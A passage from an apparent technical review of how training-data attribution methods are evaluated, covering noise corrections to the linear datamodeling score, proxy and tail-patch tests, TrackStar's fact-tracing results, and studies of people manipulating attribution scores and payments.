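Vary and colleagues also derive bounds on the error for a given number of training runs, N. With seed averaging and the best choice of R, the bound shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many runs. With the correction, it shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many. On CIFAR-10, the two-seed correction had much less bias than plain averaging over 20 seeds.

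Published scores mostly use five seeds, so a corrected score is not directly comparable with them. To predict the five-seed score from the same estimates, a tester divides the corrected correlation by √(1 + λ/5). In tests on the three settings above, this matched the accuracy of ordinary five-seed evaluation while using 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer training runs, which would cut the standard 500 runs to between about 100 and 240. Using two seeds instead of five on the same subsets would by itself cut the runs by a factor of 2.5.

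### Too few subsets also lower the score

The sample Spearman correlation is biased when the number of subsets is small. Its expected value from M subsets is

((M − 2)ρ + 3τ)/(M + 1),

where ρ is the true Spearman correlation and τ is the true Kendall correlation. Kendall's measure takes every pair of subsets and subtracts the share that the two rankings order differently from the share that they order the same way. For weak correlations between normally distributed quantities, τ is about two thirds of ρ, so the expected score is about M/(M + 1) of the true one. That is a loss of 20% with four subsets but only 1% with 100.

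The correction, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948, uses the sample values of both measures:

corrected score = ((M + 1) × Spearman − 3 × Kendall)/(M − 2).

In the earlier example, five subsets with two neighbouring pairs swapped gave a Spearman correlation of 0.8. The rankings agree on eight of the ten pairs, so Kendall's measure is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the corrected score is (6 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.6)/3 = 1.0, which is clearly too high for rankings that disagree. The correction is right only on average and can be far off for a single query. It is useful because the LDS averages over many queries, which reduces random errors but not systematic bias.

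Vary and colleagues tested this with TRAK scores on CIFAR-10, using the score from 300 subsets as the reference. With the correction, 32 subsets were as accurate as 96 without it, and four subsets gave a typical error of 3.2%. The four-subset result still took 160 training runs, because each subset's output was an average over 40 seeds, and it also relied on averaging over 2,000 queries. Another experiment with five seeds per subset showed similar gains. At the standard 100 subsets the bias is small, so the correction mainly helps testers who have to use fewer.

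### Forecasting the score of a larger ensemble

The same reasoning applies to the noise in attribution scores, which developers reduce by averaging over several trained models. Let c be the noise variance of one model's predictions divided by the variance of the noise-free predictions. If K models give a correlation of ρ_K, then E models should give about

ρ_K × √((1 + c/K)/(1 + c/E)).

The tester estimates c from how much the predictions of different models disagree. If c is 4 and the method scores 0.20 with two models, its forecast score with ten models is 0.20 × √(3/1.4) = 0.29, and no number of models would raise it above 0.35.

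Forecasts from two models were within 0.008 of the measured LDS on CIFAR-10 and QNLI and within 0.005 on WikiText-2. The exception was TRAK on CIFAR-10, where noisy scores meant the forecast needed five models. Forecasting reduces attribution work but not retraining. It also helps testers tell whether a method scored low because its estimates are wrong or because it used too few models.

### Assumptions behind the savings

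The noise formulas assume that the seeds used for retraining are independent of those used to produce the attribution scores. A tester can ensure this by never computing scores from the models used for evaluation. It is harder to guarantee that the retraining runs are independent of one another. In the WikiText-2 experiment, all subsets share the same 20 seeds, so runs on different subsets are not fully independent. Vary and colleagues remove the offset that each seed adds to every subset's output, but say that some dependence can remain.

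The noise correction works on Pearson correlations, while the LDS uses Spearman's. Vary and colleagues convert between them with

Spearman = (6/π) arcsin(Pearson/2),

which holds when predictions and expected outputs together follow a normal distribution. Across 220 combinations of dataset, method and numbers of models and seeds, the observed difference between the two measures stayed within 0.006 of what a normal distribution predicts. The conversion is therefore a good approximation here, although the data were not exactly normal. On WikiText-2, the departure from normality grew as they averaged more seeds.

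The correction is also incomplete on very noisy queries. As a safeguard, the estimated signal variance in the experiments could not fall below a quarter of the observed variance. This limit takes effect when λ/R is above 3, which with two seeds means λ above 6. The median λ on CIFAR-10 is 3.43, so some of the test images probably exceed 6.

The reference scores for the noise experiments came from the same correction, applied to other seeds. Agreement with them shows that the method needs fewer runs to reach a stable answer, but it can't reveal an error shared by the method's scores and the reference scores. This risk is small on CIFAR-10, where the main experiment's reference used 20 seeds per subset and needed little correction.

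### Banks of retrained models

The most effective way to save retraining is to reuse it, and Vary and colleagues released the outputs of the models they trained:

| Dataset and model | Subsets | Seeds per subset | Training runs | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 300 | 40 | 12,000 | 2,000 |
| QNLI, BERT | 400 | 20 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 400 | 20 | 8,000 | 481 |

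At 17 seconds per run, the CIFAR-10 bank represents about 57 GPU-hours. Every subset contains half of the training data.

Ilyas and colleagues published an older and much larger bank, which holds the predictions of four million networks trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 or of Functional Map of the World, a collection of satellite images. The subsets contain 20%, 50% or 75% of each dataset, and some CIFAR-10 subsets contain 10%. A developer can therefore check whether a method that does well on random halves of CIFAR-10 also does well on random tenths. Vary and colleagues' banks have many seeds per subset, which makes them better for measuring noise.

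A bank of retrained networks applies only to one model, dataset and training procedure, so changing the learning rate or the architecture means training every network again. Stored outputs cover only a fixed set of queries, and testing a new photograph requires the networks themselves.

These savings don't make the LDS practical to compute for language model pretraining. Training 500 models on halves of C4 would take as much compute as 250 complete pretraining runs, so a fivefold saving still leaves the equivalent of 50. Researchers who test attribution methods on language models have therefore changed the experiment.

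### Fine-tuning in place of pretraining

The most common substitute treats the fine-tuning data as the whole training set. The tester starts every run from the same pretrained model, fine-tunes it on different subsets and applies the usual tests. The GPT-2 evaluation of MAGIC by Quirke and colleagues works this way, as do two of the banks above. One WikiText-2 run passes over about 2,300 chunks of text three times, so thousands of runs are practical.

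Fine-tuning a model with seven or eight billion parameters still takes enough compute to limit removal tests. *Daunce* ran one at this scale, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 math examples and Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 instruction-following examples. A separate removal list for each of the 2,000 math test questions, with six removal sizes and three seeds, would have required 2,000 × 6 × 3 = 36,000 fine-tuning runs per method. *Daunce* instead summed each training example's scores over all the test questions and made one shared removal list, which needs 18 runs per method.

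The test used only questions that the fully trained model answered correctly with all three seeds, which reduces the number of answers that flip by chance. Removing the examples that *Daunce* ranked highest made the model fail more math questions than removing those chosen by LoGra, an influence-function method with compressed gradients. On instruction following, LoGra was slightly better when 5,000 examples were removed, and *Daunce* was better when more were removed.

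A test that uses a shared list rewards a method for finding examples that help with math in general, even if it can't identify which examples led to a particular answer. The instruction-following test also removed up to 17,500 of the 20,000 examples, which is closer to choosing a small training set than to finding what an answer depended on. The comparison has no random-removal control, so it doesn't show how much accuracy would have fallen if the same number of examples had been removed at random.

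Fine-tuning runs give the real counterfactual for questions about the fine-tuning data alone. Using them as a substitute for pretraining runs requires assuming that attribution methods are about as accurate in both stages. None of these experiments tests that assumption, and it may not hold, because a pretrained model has already learned much of what the fine-tuning examples contain, as the FTRACE experiments showed. Pretraining also takes far more steps, so approximation errors have more opportunity to accumulate.

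### Smaller proxy models

A tester can instead keep the pretraining data and shrink the model. Compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the smallest model that Chang and colleagues pretrained, with 154 million parameters, takes about a fiftieth as much compute as their largest. A 500-run LDS on the small model would take about as much compute as five complete pretraining runs of the large one. The noise correction would reduce this to between 1 and 2.5 runs.

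Using small models as a substitute for large ones assumes that changing the training data affects both similarly. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested this by comparing the predictions of small and large language models across different choices of training data. The predictions were generally highly correlated, though the effects were not identical. This is direct evidence for using small models, and fine-tuning lacks similar evidence as a substitute.

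However, a high correlation between the two models doesn't guarantee that a method which predicts the small model also predicts the large one. Suppose the two models' outputs have a Pearson correlation of b across subsets, and a method's predictions have a correlation of a with the small model's outputs. The method's correlation with the large model can then be anywhere in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

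With b = 0.8 and a = 0.4, a typical score for a good low-compute method, the range is −0.23 to 0.87. With a = 0.98, it is 0.66 to 0.90. The extremes are unlikely, but a weak score on a proxy is, by itself, little evidence of how the method would score on the large model.

Influence also seems to change with model size for factual questions. When Chang and colleagues applied TrackStar to models of 154 million, one billion and eight billion parameters, its top-ranked passages were more likely to state the queried fact for larger models and for models trained on more tokens. The three models answered 16.3%, 28.0% and 32.4% of factual prompts correctly, and a small proxy can't be used to find where the large model learned a fact that the proxy can't recall.

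### Short continuation runs

Someone who downloads a model usually has only its final parameters and can't repeat its training. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) proposes further training as the reference for this situation:

1. Continue training the final model on the full training set, and record the change in the output.
2. Return to the final model, continue training without one example, and record the change again.
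3. Subtract the first change from the second.

Suppose the dog's margin is 2.20 in the final model, 2.35 after further training on all the data, and 2.33 after further training without one photograph. The effect of leaving out the photograph is 2.33 − 2.35 = −0.02. Comparing 2.33 with 2.20 would suggest that the omission helped. Subtracting 2.35 instead deals with the problem in the ImageNet experiment, where extra training changed the loss even with no data deleted. The result still depends on random choices such as the order of the data, so a tester needs to repeat the comparison with several orders.

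This procedure measures how sensitive the final model is to an example, not how much the example contributed to it. If the network learned something from a photograph early in training and many other photographs now reinforce it, leaving that photograph out of further training may make no difference. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* makes this distinction explicit and proposes measuring sensitivity in place of contribution when training can't be rerun from the start.

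Further training is therefore a reasonable reference for a method that claims to measure sensitivity. As a substitute for full retraining, it has the same weakness as warm-start retraining. Epifano and colleagues pointed out that nobody has shown that warm starts agree with cold starts on large datasets. Further training also needs a new run for every deleted example or group, so even this test takes a lot of compute for a large model.

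### The tail-patch score

The tail-patch score reduces the continuation to one step. Chang and colleagues introduced it because their model was too large to retrain. For each query, the tester:

1. takes the ten training passages that a method ranks highest;
2. starts from the final model and takes one training step on one of those passages, with the same settings as in pretraining;
3. measures how much the probability of the queried answer changed;
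4. restores the final model and repeats this for the other nine passages;
5. averages the changes over the ten passages and over all queries.

The evaluation used 5,415 factual queries and took 54,150 steps per method, each on one passage. A pretraining step used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, and no passage is longer than one such sequence. Testing one method therefore processes at most as much text as about 53 of the model's 187,000 pretraining steps. Restoring the model and recomputing the answer's probability adds some work.

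The score assumes that the effect of seeing a passage once more at the end of training reflects the effect it had during training. But a passage that taught the model a fact early on may now have almost no gradient, and a passage the model never trained on can still raise the answer's probability.

It also favours gradient methods by design. For plain SGD with learning rate η, one step on a passage z changes the log-probability of the answer to q by approximately

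η ∇L(q)ᵀ ∇L(z),

where L(q) is the loss on the answer. This is the dot product that TracIn computes at the last checkpoint. A good tail-patch score therefore partly confirms that the gradient formula describes one more gradient step. BM25 has no such advantage.

The size of the score also depends on the query, because the same increase in an answer's log-odds changes its probability most when the probability is near 0.5. An increase of 0.1 raises the probability by about 2.5 percentage points at 0.5 but only 0.1 points at 0.99. An average over queries therefore gives little weight to facts the model knows well, although people often want to trace those answers.

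### What TrackStar found that text search did not

Chang and colleagues used the score to compare TrackStar with text search on their eight-billion-parameter model. In the first experiment, each method searched 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, with T-REx labels showing which facts each sentence states. In the second, each method searched all 365 million passages of C4, the model's training data. Gecko is a neural text-embedding model that, like BM25, does not use the model under study.

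| Method | MRR, Wikipedia | Tail-patch, Wikipedia | MRR, C4 | Tail-patch, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TRAK | 0.001 | −0.02% | – | – |
| Gradient dot product | – | – | 0.003 | +0.04% |
| Gradient cosine | – | – | 0.252 | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |
| Sentences labelled as stating the fact | – | +0.52% | – | – |

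BM25 and Gecko were much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact. But one training step on TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability more than twice as much as one step on BM25's, and more than one step on the labelled sentences. TrackStar kept its advantage over BM25 when Chang and colleagues reworded the prompts in two other ways, and when they counted only the top-ranked passage (+1.90% for TrackStar, +0.81% for BM25 and +0.89% for the labelled sentences).

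The MRR figures for C4 are less certain than those for Wikipedia. C4 has no labels, so another language model judged whether each passage supports the fact. In a manual check, 13% of the passages it accepted did not support the fact, and 11% of those it rejected did. These errors are too small to explain BM25's lead.

TRAK's score depends heavily on the size of the candidate set. When Chang and colleagues ranked each fact's sources among 300 distractors, as earlier work had done, TRAK had an MRR of 0.401. With all 19.6 million sentences, its MRR fell to 0.001. They attribute most of the drop to TRAK's lack of gradient normalization and to its weighting of a whole passage by average token probability. In a related comparison, weighting each token separately raised the MRR to 0.122.

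Gradient length also explains why the dot product and the cosine performed differently on C4. The dot product mostly retrieved long, irrelevant passages, though it would pick the passages with the largest tail-patch effect if the one-step formula were exact and the gradients complete. A likely reason is that the methods compress each gradient to 65,536 numbers, and the resulting error grows with the gradient's length, so a long passage can get a high score by chance. Even compressed, the gradients for C4 take up 87 terabytes.

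Many of TrackStar's passages plausibly influence the answer without stating it. For a question about the native language of the Dutch poet Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage says he was born in Amsterdam. Others mention only the answer. At least 62% of the passages retrieved from C4 contained some part of the answer's name, which could make the model more likely to produce it for any question of the same type.

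Measuring how much one training step on a retrieved passage raises the probability of the answer may give a high score to a passage that makes that answer more likely for any prompt. For a question about a word's language, TrackStar retrieved a passage that repeats the phrase "English and All Languages" many times. A training step on this passage could make "English" more likely whether or not the prompt concerns that word. A useful control would measure how much the same step raises the probability of "English" as an answer to unrelated questions, and subtract that increase from the score.

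The test also covers facts the model gets wrong, because each query pairs a prompt with the correct answer. The model got 1,592 of the 5,415 wrong. TrackStar's tail-patch score on Wikipedia was +1.42% for those facts and +0.69% for the ones the model knew. BM25 scored lower on both groups but showed the same pattern (+0.66% and +0.30%), so part of the score reflects how much room the model had to learn.

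Some indirect evidence suggests that the tail-patch result would hold under retraining. In the FTRACE experiments with retrained models, removing the passages labelled as stating a fact also did less damage than removing those chosen by the best gradient method. The two tests give different results for TRAK, though, which did more damage than BM25 in the original experiment but had no positive tail-patch effect here. Differences in the models, the candidate sets and TRAK's settings could explain this.

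On a model small enough to retrain, such as GPT-2, a tester could check tail-patch scores directly against the LDS. The tester would compute tail-patch scores for several methods, using the fine-tuning data behind the WikiText-2 bank, and see whether they rank the methods in the same order as the LDS. Chang and colleagues do not make this comparison. Until someone does, a higher tail-patch score is good evidence that further training on a method's passages would change the finished model's predictions, but weaker evidence that those passages explain how the model came to give its answer.

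## Deliberate manipulation of attribution scores

The tests described so far assume that nobody is trying to change the scores, which is doubtful once scores decide who gets paid. In July 2026, SOCAN, a Canadian music rights society with more than 200,000 members, approved Musical AI as an attribution partner, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Canada's SOCAN names Musical AI as its attribution partner*. Musical AI estimates what proportion of an AI-generated track traces back to particular recordings and compositions. Thubron, in *Sony's new system can identify original tracks inside AI-generated music*, describes a Sony system with a similar aim. A songwriter paid according to such an estimate has a reason to raise it, and a company that pays songwriters this way may have a reason to lower it.

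An attribution method can pass every accuracy test and still be easy to exploit. In an example from *A Marketplace for Data* (2018), sellers A and B offer identical data, so the Shapley value gives each of them half of the payment. If A then sells a second copy, each of the three copies earns a third, and A collects two thirds. The model is no more accurate than before, and the Shapley values are exact both times.

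A manipulator who contributes data controls only their own examples. One who takes part in distributed training also controls the model updates they send to other participants. One who owns the model controls the training run, the choice of attribution method and the scores that other people see.

### Copies and shell companies

*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) tested how copying data affects Shapley values, using a logistic regression model that classified handwritten digits. An honest party supplied 0s and 8s. Another party supplied 2s and 8s and added up to four copies of its data under extra identities. As the number of copies rose, the copier's total Shapley value across its identities increased and the honest party's fell. The copier's gain disappeared when the Shapley values were computed from a redesigned measure of usefulness instead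 of accuracy.

The Banzhaf value and the leave-one-out value also resist copying when the copies don't change the model's performance, according to *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020). Both have drawbacks in the example with two identical sellers. The leave-one-out value is zero for both, as it was for the two copies of the dog photograph. Under the Banzhaf value, A's total stays at 1/2 after the copying but B's falls from 1/2 to 1/4, so A still collects two thirds if the owner divides a fixed sum in proportion to these values.

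A contributor can also gain by splitting its data without copying any of it. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call this a shell company attack. It works against schemes that compute Shapley values with each contributor's whole dataset as one player. Suppose one, two, three and four blocks of data are worth 50, 75, 88 and 94 points in total, and two contributors own two blocks each. Each receives 47 points. If one of them registers its blocks under two company names, the other's dataset adds 75 points when it joins first, 38 when it joins second and 19 when it joins last. The other contributor receives the average, 44 points, which leaves 50 for the one that split its data.

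Lee and colleagues prove that only one rule satisfies their fairness conditions, which include immunity to splitting. This rule gives a group the sum of its members' individual Shapley values, which is 47 in this example however the contributors register. Their algorithm estimates this sum with far fewer training runs than estimating every individual value to the same accuracy, but it still needs at least two runs for almost every subset size, or roughly 100,000 for 50,000 photographs. The rule does not solve the copying problem, since seller A's two identical items would still earn two thirds.

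### Contributors who alter their examples

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, studied a contributor who makes small changes to real examples before supplying them. In their payment scheme, the 100 training examples with the highest scores for each query earn a fixed amount each. A contributor's compensation share is the fraction of all these payments that it receives:

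(its appearances in the top-100 lists) / (100 × number of queries).

In the main image experiments, a developer trained a model on 10,000 examples and later updated it with 1,000 more, 100 of which came from the manipulator. The manipulator could not see the other contributors' data, the model's parameters or the scores. In one version of the attack, it could only query the earlier model for predictions. This version relies on the tendency of many attribution methods to give unusual examples high scores. The table shows the manipulator's compensation share, with random changes of matching size as a control:

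| Data and model | Attribution method | Unaltered | Random changes | Deliberate changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | Influence function | 0.98% | 0.97% | 6.31% |
| Digits, multilayer perceptron | Data Shapley | 1.12% | – | 2.18% |
| MNIST, convolutional network | TRAK | 1.12% | 1.17% | 6.68% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TRAK | 0.95% | 1.25% | 1.76% |
| Shakespeare text, NanoGPT | TRAK | 0.35% | – | 0.92% |

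The deliberate changes multiplied the manipulator's pay by 1.9 to 6.4. On CIFAR-10, random changes produced more than a third of the gain, so the deliberate part of the effect was modest. In another version, the manipulator knew the kind of data and the training procedure, and its share grew to 2–5 times the original. The share still doubled on CIFAR-10 when the manipulator assumed a ResNet-9 and the developer used a ResNet-18.

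Wang and colleagues' main results cover pay but not the updated model's accuracy, which probably changes very little when 100 of 11,000 examples are altered. It is less clear whether the higher scores were wrong. Barshan and colleagues found that outliers can have large real effects on a model, so the altered images may have been as influential as their scores implied. Retraining without those images would show whether they were. If the scores were right, the problem is the payment rule, which rewards influence whether or not it improves the model.

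### Participants in distributed training

In federated learning, a server sends the current model to several participants, each trains it on private data, and the server averages the updates they return. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested whether one participant could inflate its credit in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*. They used ten participants, each with about 3,000 images from only some of the classes. The server assigned credit with the federated Shapley value, which adds up each participant's contribution to performance over the training rounds.

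The manipulator was the participant ranked last in an honest run. It added a small number of synthetic images to its local training, chosen to make its updates look useful and ordinary. This table gives its new rank out of ten, with the change in the shared model's accuracy in percentage points:

| Dataset | ResNet-18 | WRN-28-10 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2nd (+0.8) | 6th (+7.1) | 4th (−1.9) |
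| FashionMNIST | 6th (−0.9) | 7th (−4.4) | 5th (−3.6) |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 6th (−2.9) | 7th (+2.1) | 6th (−2.4) |

The manipulating participant ended with between 7% and 17% of the credit, compared with 10% under an equal split. In eight of the nine settings it had started at or near zero, partly because Gao and colleagues subtract the lowest score from every score before computing shares. Participants that already ranked high gained little. The manipulation also shifted credit under leave-one-out scoring, so a rule that resists copying can fail against a different manipulation.

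Accuracy fell by 1.9 points or more in five of the nine settings, although Gao and colleagues say that the attack doesn't degrade it. The 7.1-point rise could be noise between runs, or the synthetic images could have helped by supplying classes that the participant's own data lacked. If the images did help, the Shapley value would be measuring a real contribution, and the deception would be that the participant got credit for data it never collected.

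They tested one defense, trimming, in which the server discards updates that lie far from the others. It found the manipulator with a precision and recall of at most 0.02, compared with 0.10 for picking a participant at random. Trimming uses little extra compute, but it failed because the manipulator's updates resembled honest ones. Gao and colleagues state that no defense exists specifically to protect participants' credit in federated learning, but *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (2025) had already proposed Truth-Shapley, a payment rule that resists another kind of overvaluation. It is not known whether Truth-Shapley would also resist this kind.

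### Owners who control the model

Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, kept the training data fixed and calculated the influence scores honestly, but let the owner choose the model. Many models have nearly the same accuracy and different influential examples, so an owner can look for one that favors a chosen contributor. They tested this on linear classifiers that used features from a pretrained network. For each of 50 randomly chosen training images, they tried to make that image the most influential in the whole training set:

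| Dataset | Honest accuracy | Success with a loss of at most 3 points | Best success rate | Accuracy loss at the best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.8% | 64% | 90% | 5.7 points |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 92.2% | 88% | 94% | 5.4 points |
| Caltech-101 | 94.9% | 74% | 85% | 3.8 points |

Simply giving the chosen image more weight in training never put it first. The attack was less reliable when the scores came from a test set that the owner had not seen. Yadav and colleagues also prove that, for some combinations of data, no logistic regression model can move a given example into the top ranks. A contributor can't tell from the proof whether their own dataset is one of those cases.

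In another experiment, a model was altered without changing any of its predicted classes, so comparing predictions would not have exposed the change. Its influence scores were then used to reweight the training data, which was intended to make a new model fairer. The alteration widened the new model's gap between groups by up to 16 percentage points, with similar accuracy.

Yadav and colleagues suggest two defenses but do not test them. One is a cryptographic proof that the owner trained the model honestly. The other is a check that the model is at a minimum of its training loss, as influence functions assume. That check would also flag many honestly trained neural networks, because developers usually stop training before the model converges.

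Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could try several attribution methods and report whichever supports their claim, without altering anything. Agreeing on the method and its settings before anyone computes scores would limit this.

### Letting a weaker party check the scores

The owner could also compute the scores honestly but report different ones. Yadav and colleagues point out that an auditor can often detect invented numbers. In logistic regression with d input features, a table of influence scores for many queries has rank at most d, so at most d of its columns determine the rest. The auditor can check this without seeing the training data by supplying slightly more than d queries. However, halving every score leaves the rank unchanged and would halve the payments if the owner pays a fixed price per unit of score.

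*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) uses this halving to explain why checking the scores' prediction error isn't enough either. A contributor could retrain models on random subsets and find that the scores have a mean squared error of 0.22. This error is good if no additive scores could do better, but poor if the best possible error is 0.022. The contributor therefore needs to know how far the scores' error is from the best possible error, without computing the best scores.

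In their protocol, the stronger party is the Prover and the weaker one the Verifier:

1. The Verifier sends the Prover a list of random training subsets with random seeds, and secretly marks some of them.
2. The Prover trains a model on every subset and returns the models along with its attribution scores.
3. The Verifier retrains the marked models and stops if any of them differs from the Prover's version.
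4. The Verifier uses the returned models to estimate the error of the scores and the lowest error that any additive scores could reach. It accepts the scores if the gap is at most ε.

The lowest error is the part of the output's variance that comes from interactions between examples. The Verifier can estimate it from pairs of models trained on overlapping subsets. If effects add up, the similarity of the two outputs falls linearly as the overlap shrinks, and interactions make the relationship nonlinear.

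Karchmer and colleagues prove that a Prover, even with unlimited compute, can get the Verifier to accept bad scores only with a small probability that the Verifier chooses. The Verifier's number of training runs grows with 1/ε², regardless of dataset size, and would grow with 1/ε³ without the Prover's help. For ε = 0.1, those terms are 100 and 1,000, before constant factors.

The Verifier checks total error, which can hide a large change for a few people. Suppose 10,000 photographs each have a true score of 0.003, and the test uses random halves of the data, with each photograph coded as 1 if present and −1 if absent. The gap is then the sum of the squared changes to the scores. Halving every score gives a gap of 10,000 × 0.0015² = 0.0225, so a Verifier with ε = 0.02 would probably catch it. Raising the scores of one contributor's 100 photographs from 0.003 to 0.013 more than quadruples that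 contributor's credit, but the gap is only 100 × 0.01² = 0.01, so the same Verifier would accept the scores. Catching this change requires ε below 0.01, which puts 1/ε² above 10,000 training runs.

That is feasible for a small image classifier but not for a large language model. The protocol also requires both parties to have the training data and to reproduce each other's models closely enough to compare them. It would not detect altered or copied examples, because the scores would be correct for the data the contributors supplied.

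### Scoring robustness, and the missing benchmark

Wang and colleagues report shares of pay, Yadav and colleagues report success rates, and Gao and colleagues report ranks, so their results don't show which attribution method is hardest to manipulate. A natural shared measure is the change in a participant's credit, or in the average rank of its examples, per point of accuracy lost.

Suppose a contributor owns 100 of 10,000 photographs and receives 1.0% of the credit. One manipulation raises this share to 3.0%, moves the contributor's photographs from an average rank of 5,000 to 1,500, and lowers accuracy from 92.0% to 91.5%. The contributor gains 2.0/0.5 = 4 percentage points of credit, or 3,500/0.5 = 7,000 places in rank, for each point of accuracy lost. A weaker manipulation raises the share to only 1.5% and lowers accuracy to 91.99%. Its ratio of credit gained to accuracy lost is higher,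 at 0.5/0.01 = 50, although the contributor gains much less. If accuracy doesn't change, the ratio is undefined.

A better measure is the largest gain found within a fixed accuracy loss. With a limit of 1 point, that gain is 2.0 points of credit here. If random changes of the same size raise the credit by 0.2 points, the gain from manipulation is 1.8 points. Yadav and colleagues use a 3-point limit in this way. That limit would keep seven of the nine settings in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and a 1-point limit would keep four.

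Even this measure gives only a lower bound on a method's vulnerability, because somebody may find a stronger manipulation later. It also needs to be paired with a measure of accuracy, such as the LDS. A rule that pays every registered example the same amount can't be manipulated by altering examples, but it doesn't identify which examples influenced the model.

*Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) calculates how far influence scores could move in the worst case when the training distribution shifts slightly. The paper addresses noise and ordinary shifts in data, but a worst-case limit would also cover deliberate changes of the same size. In the paper, a standard Euclidean analysis could not certify the order of any pair of ranked examples.

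The published test lists of OpenDataVal, dattri, Quanda, DATE-LM and Bergson don't include deliberate manipulation. The closest test is probably the disguised questions in Li and colleagues' FakeWiki benchmark, which change the query without tampering with the training data or scores.

One likely reason is that manipulation is hard to put in a fixed dataset. A manipulator adapts to the attribution method and the payment rule, so examples altered to fool TRAK may not fool Data Shapley. Attacks also transfer poorly between settings. When Gao and colleagues adapted Wang and colleagues' two attacks to federated learning, the attacks raised the last-ranked participant only to sixth and eighth place, while the attack Gao and colleagues designed raised it to fourth. A fair benchmark would therefore have to search for a new manipulation for each method, retraining the model and recomputing the scores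 each time.

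## Why the same methods rank differently

A change of test can reverse a ranking even when the model, the data and the attribution scores stay the same. The main tests differ in four ways:

| Test | What the tester changes | Model it describes | Scores that count | What the reference value means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-example retraining | Deletes one example | One run, or an average over seeds | Those of the deleted examples | Change in the output |
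| LDS | Deletes a random part of the training set | Average over seeds (one run in MAGIC's version) | All | Output after training on each subset |
| Removal test | Deletes the top-ranked examples | Average over a few seeds | The top k | Fall in the output, or a flipped answer |
| Fact tracing | Nothing | The trained model | Mainly the top | The passage states the fact |
| Planted behavior | Adds examples before training | The trained model | Mainly the top | The example belongs to the group that caused the behavior |
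| Identical-class test | Nothing | The trained model | The first | The example has the predicted class |
| Tail-patch score | Adds one training step | The trained model | The top ten | Rise in the answer's probability |
| Data selection | Trains on the selected examples | A new model | Those above the cutoff | Performance on a task |

### One model or the average over seeds

Zhang and colleagues point out that the LDS can't evaluate attribution for one specific checkpoint. Which method ranks first can depend on whether the evaluation uses one run or an average over runs.

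Suppose one method perfectly predicts the average output over seeds, and another perfectly predicts how one particular run would have turned out on each subset. With the median noise ratio of 3.43 that Vary and colleagues estimated for CIFAR-10, and with seed noise that is unrelated from one subset to the next, the Pearson correlations would be:

| What the tester measures | Method that predicts the average | Method that predicts one run |
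|---|---|---|
| Average of five other runs | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| That particular run | 0.48 | 1.00 |

Both methods are perfect at what they set out to predict, and each loses badly on the other's target.

### Diffuse and concentrated influence

The earlier example of one strong dog photograph and 10,000 weak ones showed that the LDS and a removal test can favor different methods. To compare more tests, suppose a training set has 1,000 examples whose effects add up exactly, with no seed noise. Ten examples each raise the output by 1. Of the other 990, half raise it by 0.2 each and half lower it by 0.2 each. One method scores the ten strong examples correctly and the rest as zero, while another scores the 990 weak examples correctly and the ten strong ones as zero.

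The squared effects sum to 10 × 1² = 10 for the strong examples and 990 × 0.2² = 39.6 for the weak ones, so the correlations on random halves are √(10/49.6) = 0.45 and √(39.6/49.6) = 0.89. Other tests of the same two methods would give:

| Test | Right only on the ten | Right only on the 990 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation on random halves | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Fall in output after deleting the top 10 | 10 | 2 |
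| Fall in output after deleting the top 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Fall in output after deleting the top 100 | 10 | 20 |
| Leave-one-out, Pearson correlation | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Leave-one-out, Spearman correlation | 0.20 | 0.98 |

The last two rows show that even the choice of correlation matters. Spearman correlation does not account for how much larger the ten strong effects are, which widens the gap between the methods. The dattri library by Deng and colleagues uses Pearson for the leave-one-out test and Spearman for the LDS.

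*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses both kinds of measure for the related problem of finding which parts of a prompt led to a language model's answer. It deletes the k highest-scoring parts to test how well a method finds the k most important sources, and computes an LDS from other deletions. Both measures take little compute because deleting part of a prompt requires no retraining.

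Real methods also rank differently on removal tests and LDS. SOURCE flipped the most CIFAR-10 predictions in its removal test but did not have the highest LDS. Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, found a related pattern in diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many steps. They deleted the 2% or 10% of training images ranked highest for a generated image, then retrained. The loss on that image rose more when the ranking came from an influence function with EK-FAC than when it came from TRAK or the other baselines.

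The same influence function predicted the size of the changes poorly. It often predicted that removing a group of images would lower the loss, but removal mostly raised it. A removal test doesn't reveal this error because the tester deletes only the images scored as most helpful. The influence function also had a higher LDS than TRAK, so both tests ranked it above TRAK but gave different impressions of how good it was.

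Some removal tests also pool the queries. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) computes the LDS separately for each passage of WikiText-2, but its removal test ranks training text by influence summed over 50 passages. That ranking, like *Daunce*'s shared removal list, can't show which text mattered for each passage.

### Support and cause

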